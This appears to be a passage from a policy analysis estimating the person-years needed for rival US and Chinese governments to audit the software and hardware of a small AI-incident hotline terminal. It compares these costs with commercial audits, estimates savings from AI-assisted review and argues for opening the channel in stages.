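The reading speed is the least certain assumption, so the table also includes the IBM rate of 100 lines an hour and a rate of 400, the middle of the range recommended after the Cisco study. A person-year is 1,700 hours.

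| Lines of code | At 100 lines an hour | At 150 lines an hour | At 400 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 720 hours | 480 hours | 180 hours |
| 30,000 | 7,200 hours (4.2 person-years) | 4,800 hours (2.8 person-years) | 1,800 hours (1.1 person-years) |
| 1 million | 240,000 hours (141 person-years) | 160,000 hours (94 person-years) | 60,000 hours (35 person-years) |

Reading speed changes the amount of audit needed by a factor of four, while program size changes it by a factor of more than 300. Removing features is therefore much more useful than arguing over how fast people should read.

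Few people can read code carefully for more than about four hours a day. At that pace, the eight readers would finish the text terminal in three weeks and the 30,000-line program in about seven months. The million lines would take them over 20 years, and both governments would have replaced the system by then.

A million lines is also an optimistic estimate for anything that runs on an ordinary operating system. The Linux and Windows kernels alone have tens of millions of lines, according to *seL4 is verified on RISC-V!* (2020). Reading 20 million lines at 150 an hour would take about 1,900 person-years.

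The small verified kernel seL4 avoids this problem. Reading its 9,300 lines would still take almost 1,500 hours, three times as long as reading the terminal's own code, but the governments can rerun its proof and concentrate on what the proof leaves out. Heiser (2026) notes that the proof currently applies only to a single processor core, so a terminal using several cores would lose most of the benefit. Researchers have calculated the kernel's longest possible response times on open-source, 64-bit RISC-V processors. The Nautilus Institute, Stanley Center and Technology for Global Security suggested a 32-bit RISC-V processor for CATALINK to save space, power and effort, but designers who chose it could not simply reuse that timing analysis.

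With eight readers, each government can count only on its own four, because the other side may keep a discovery to itself. If each reader has a one-in-three chance of noticing a given flaw, four will find it about 80% of the time, compared with 96% for eight.

Separate programs don't reduce the total reading time. If each government's four readers check their own 3,000 lines three times, that takes 240 hours per government and 480 in all. But nobody has to visit a rival's reading room or wonder what the other side is withholding. If the two programs share only a 500-line library for computing tags, the joint reading falls to 80 hours.

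### Proofs, builds, compilers and hardware

Reading the code is a small part of auditing a small terminal. The next table adds the other steps for a shared 3,000-line program, again with assumed team sizes. The estimates are based on 600 of those lines handling the secret keys and needing a full proof. At the seL4 team's rate of about one person-year per 300 lines, that proof would take about two person-years.

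| Task | Assumption | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on the specification and checking the protocol | 8 people for 2 months | 1.3 |
| Reading the source code | 480 hours | 0.3 |
| Proving the 600 most sensitive lines | 300 lines per person-year | 2.0 |
| Making the build reproducible and comparing results | 4 people for 1 month | 0.3 |
| Testing the compiler with independent ones | 4 people for 6 weeks | 0.5 |
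| Checking the finished binary against the source | 2 people for 3 months | 0.5 |
| Inspecting and sealing the hardware | 4 people for 3 months | 1.0 |
| **Total** | | **5.9** |

The total of about six person-years is less than a third of the time the duty officers would work in a single year. Proving all 3,000 lines would add eight person-years. A complete proof of the 30,000-line program would take 100 person-years at the same rate, so the designers would have to isolate the sensitive parts or rely on better tools.

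The estimate leaves out the time needed to write the program. It also assumes that each government uses processors from a supplier it trusts. If one government had to install the other's equipment, it would need spare devices to dismantle and a laboratory that could examine them, and hardware could become the largest item in the table.

The audit might take about nine months: two for the specification, six for the proof, and one for final checks. Four people could write the proof while others test the compiler and the build. Political approval could easily take longer than the audit. OpenSSL's American certificate took 19 months, and no rival government was involved.

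### What published audits cost

Commercial audits are much quicker. In 2016 the French company Quarkslab spent 32 working days auditing VeraCrypt, a successor to TrueCrypt, concentrating on what had changed since the TrueCrypt audit. At eight hours a day, that is 256 hours, about half of what the reading budget allows for 3,000 lines, although VeraCrypt has many times more code.

The same year, five testers from the German company Cure53 took 20 days to audit curl, which had more than 100,000 lines. Even if all five worked full-time throughout, they spent only 800 hours, or about half a minute per line, compared with almost ten minutes per line in the budget for rivals.

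That gap exists because the audits have different purposes. Commercial auditors work for a fixed fee and look first where mistakes are most likely. A hostile author would put a flaw where a hurried auditor wouldn't look, so rivals have to read every line several times. An audit by rivals would therefore cost at least as much as a commercial one.

Donors gave more than $60,000 for the TrueCrypt audit. At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, the 480 hours of reading for the terminal would cost about $85,000, and the whole audit about $1.8 million. Green Hills, an American company that makes very secure operating systems, once put the full cost of its kernel at around $1,000 a line, or $3 million for 3,000 lines. That figure included design and programming, so $1.8 million for an audit alone seems plausible. Either sum is small for two governments, which are more likely to run short of people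 with both the technical skill and the security clearance.

### The cost of a small correction

An emergency correction of 100 lines takes 16 reader-hours at the same rate, or two hours if all eight readers work at once. If the correction affects routines with another 900 lines, the readers have to cover 1,000 lines, which takes 160 reader-hours, or five days if each reader works four hours a day. The engineers then repeat the proofs and builds, and the new version runs on one terminal for a week before the other gets it.

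So an ordinary correction would take two or three weeks, although reading the changed lines takes an afternoon. During an incident, the operators would have to rely on the reduced version of the program.

Grosse describes the same conflict in choosing an operating system, which has to change slowly enough for people to review it and quickly enough to fix its flaws. A small program makes both easier, because it needs fewer fixes and each fix changes less code.

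### How much AI review would save

If AI systems take over two of the three passes through the code, human reading time for the text terminal falls from 480 hours to 160, which saves about 0.2 person-years, or 3% of the whole audit. If AI also writes most of the proof and reduces the human work on it by 80%, that saves another 1.6 person-years, and the total falls from 5.9 person-years to about 4.1.

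Agreeing on the specification and inspecting the hardware make up more than half of the remaining work. AI can draft a specification in both languages and point out contradictions, but officials still have to decide what counts as an incident. It can also compare photographs of chips, though people have to seal and guard the machines.

For the million-line system, AI would save far more, about 63 of the 94 person-years. The remaining human pass would still take 31 person-years, and each government would have to rely heavily on tools that its rival may be able to fool. If the governments trusted AI enough to drop human reading entirely, auditing the million-line system would start to look practical. But they should keep human readers for code that either side has a motive to corrupt.

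AI may help more by making audits faster than by making them cheaper. An AI can search a 100-line correction and everything connected to it within minutes, so human readers can start with the suspicious parts. Whenever a better model appears, a government could run it on the approved program in private, at little cost, and perhaps learn of an old flaw before an attacker does.

### Whether to wait for the full audit

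There is a strong case for opening some form of channel at once. Incidents are already happening, and the fastest documented military line needs two days' notice. A full audit could also go on indefinitely, since a government that has lost interest in the channel can always ask for one more test. Early use would also expose mistakes that code reviewers can't find, such as an alert that arrives intact but that the duty officer isn't authorised to open.

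Some useful steps need no new software. Ruhl suggests that the two countries could agree to discuss AI incidents on their existing hotlines, modeled on a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to warn each other of nuclear accidents. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, recommends starting with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and building more formal arrangements later. Elmgren and Koh would also start before either country's domestic system for reporting AI incidents is mature, although they accept that poor domestic information could cause confusion abroad.

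Channels gain functions over time. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, an additional link between Washington and Moscow, began carrying messages about arms activities on 1 April 1988. According to Crypto Museum, the two countries added cybersecurity incidents in 2013, and in October 2016 the United States used the link to demand an end to Russian interference. That last use is also a warning, because a link for technical facts was now carrying accusations, which Elmgren and Koh want to keep out of the AI channel.

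The main argument for waiting is that temporary arrangements tend to become permanent. The two militaries agreed on their telephone link in 2008 and added video in 2015, but a caller still has to give 48 hours' notice. An unaudited terminal could last as long. Once it had worked for a year, officials would see little reason to pay for an audit that might find an embarrassing fault, and operators would trust it because nothing had gone wrong. Intruders who had found a flaw would have good reason not to use it until a crisis.

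A false alert in the first months could also end the project. Lim and Kok quote Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, who thinks a notification system requires only that both countries recognise shared vulnerabilities, not that they first trust each other. That seems right for starting a system, but the governments would need some confidence in the equipment to keep using it after a forged message had triggered an emergency response.

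It would be better to open the channel in stages, adding each function only after its audit is finished. The governments could start with named contacts, telephone numbers and sealed lists of code words. The reduced version of the terminal, with its dozen numbered messages, could follow within months, because its specification is short and it has no free text for an attacker to exploit. The governments would add free text only after both sides had checked the code that processes it. They would compare secrets only after a separate system had been built and audited for that purpose.

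The agreement could set a deadline for each audit to keep an early stage from becoming permanent. If the deadline passed without an approved result, the terminal would keep running, but both governments would treat its messages only as requests for a telephone call. A government could still delay the audit, but it would lose the faster link too.

### When a telephone is safer

Telephones also run software, but two officials who speak regularly can ask each other unexpected questions as well as exchange code words. An intruder who controls only a text terminal would find such a conversation hard to imitate.

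Suppose setting up a call takes 15 minutes and a terminal alert arrives in one minute. The alert saves 14 minutes only if the receiving government acts before the call. If the software is unaudited, the government should use those minutes for steps it can easily reverse, such as waking its experts and saving network records. It should wait for the call before it disconnects a data centre or raises the readiness of its forces.

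Used this way, an unaudited terminal is a useful addition to the telephone, since it gives both sides the exact wording of each message and a record of when it arrived. Adding it is worse than using the telephone alone if officials act on its messages without calling, if its keys also protect other systems, if it connects to a government network, or if it stands in a room where people discuss secrets.

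Governments sometimes make a similar compromise with encryption. The report on CATALINK quotes Grosse as saying that officials who must talk securely with partners they don't fully trust may use obsolete devices, which still protect the conversation but would do little harm if an adversary obtained one. Washington and Beijing could use old equipment for the first calls if it holds no keys or designs they still need to protect.

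American and Chinese officials could exchange contacts and code words at the Miami summit, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) places in mid-December. If they began negotiating the specification for a text terminal that same week, its audit would not finish before autumn 2027 on the illustrative schedule.
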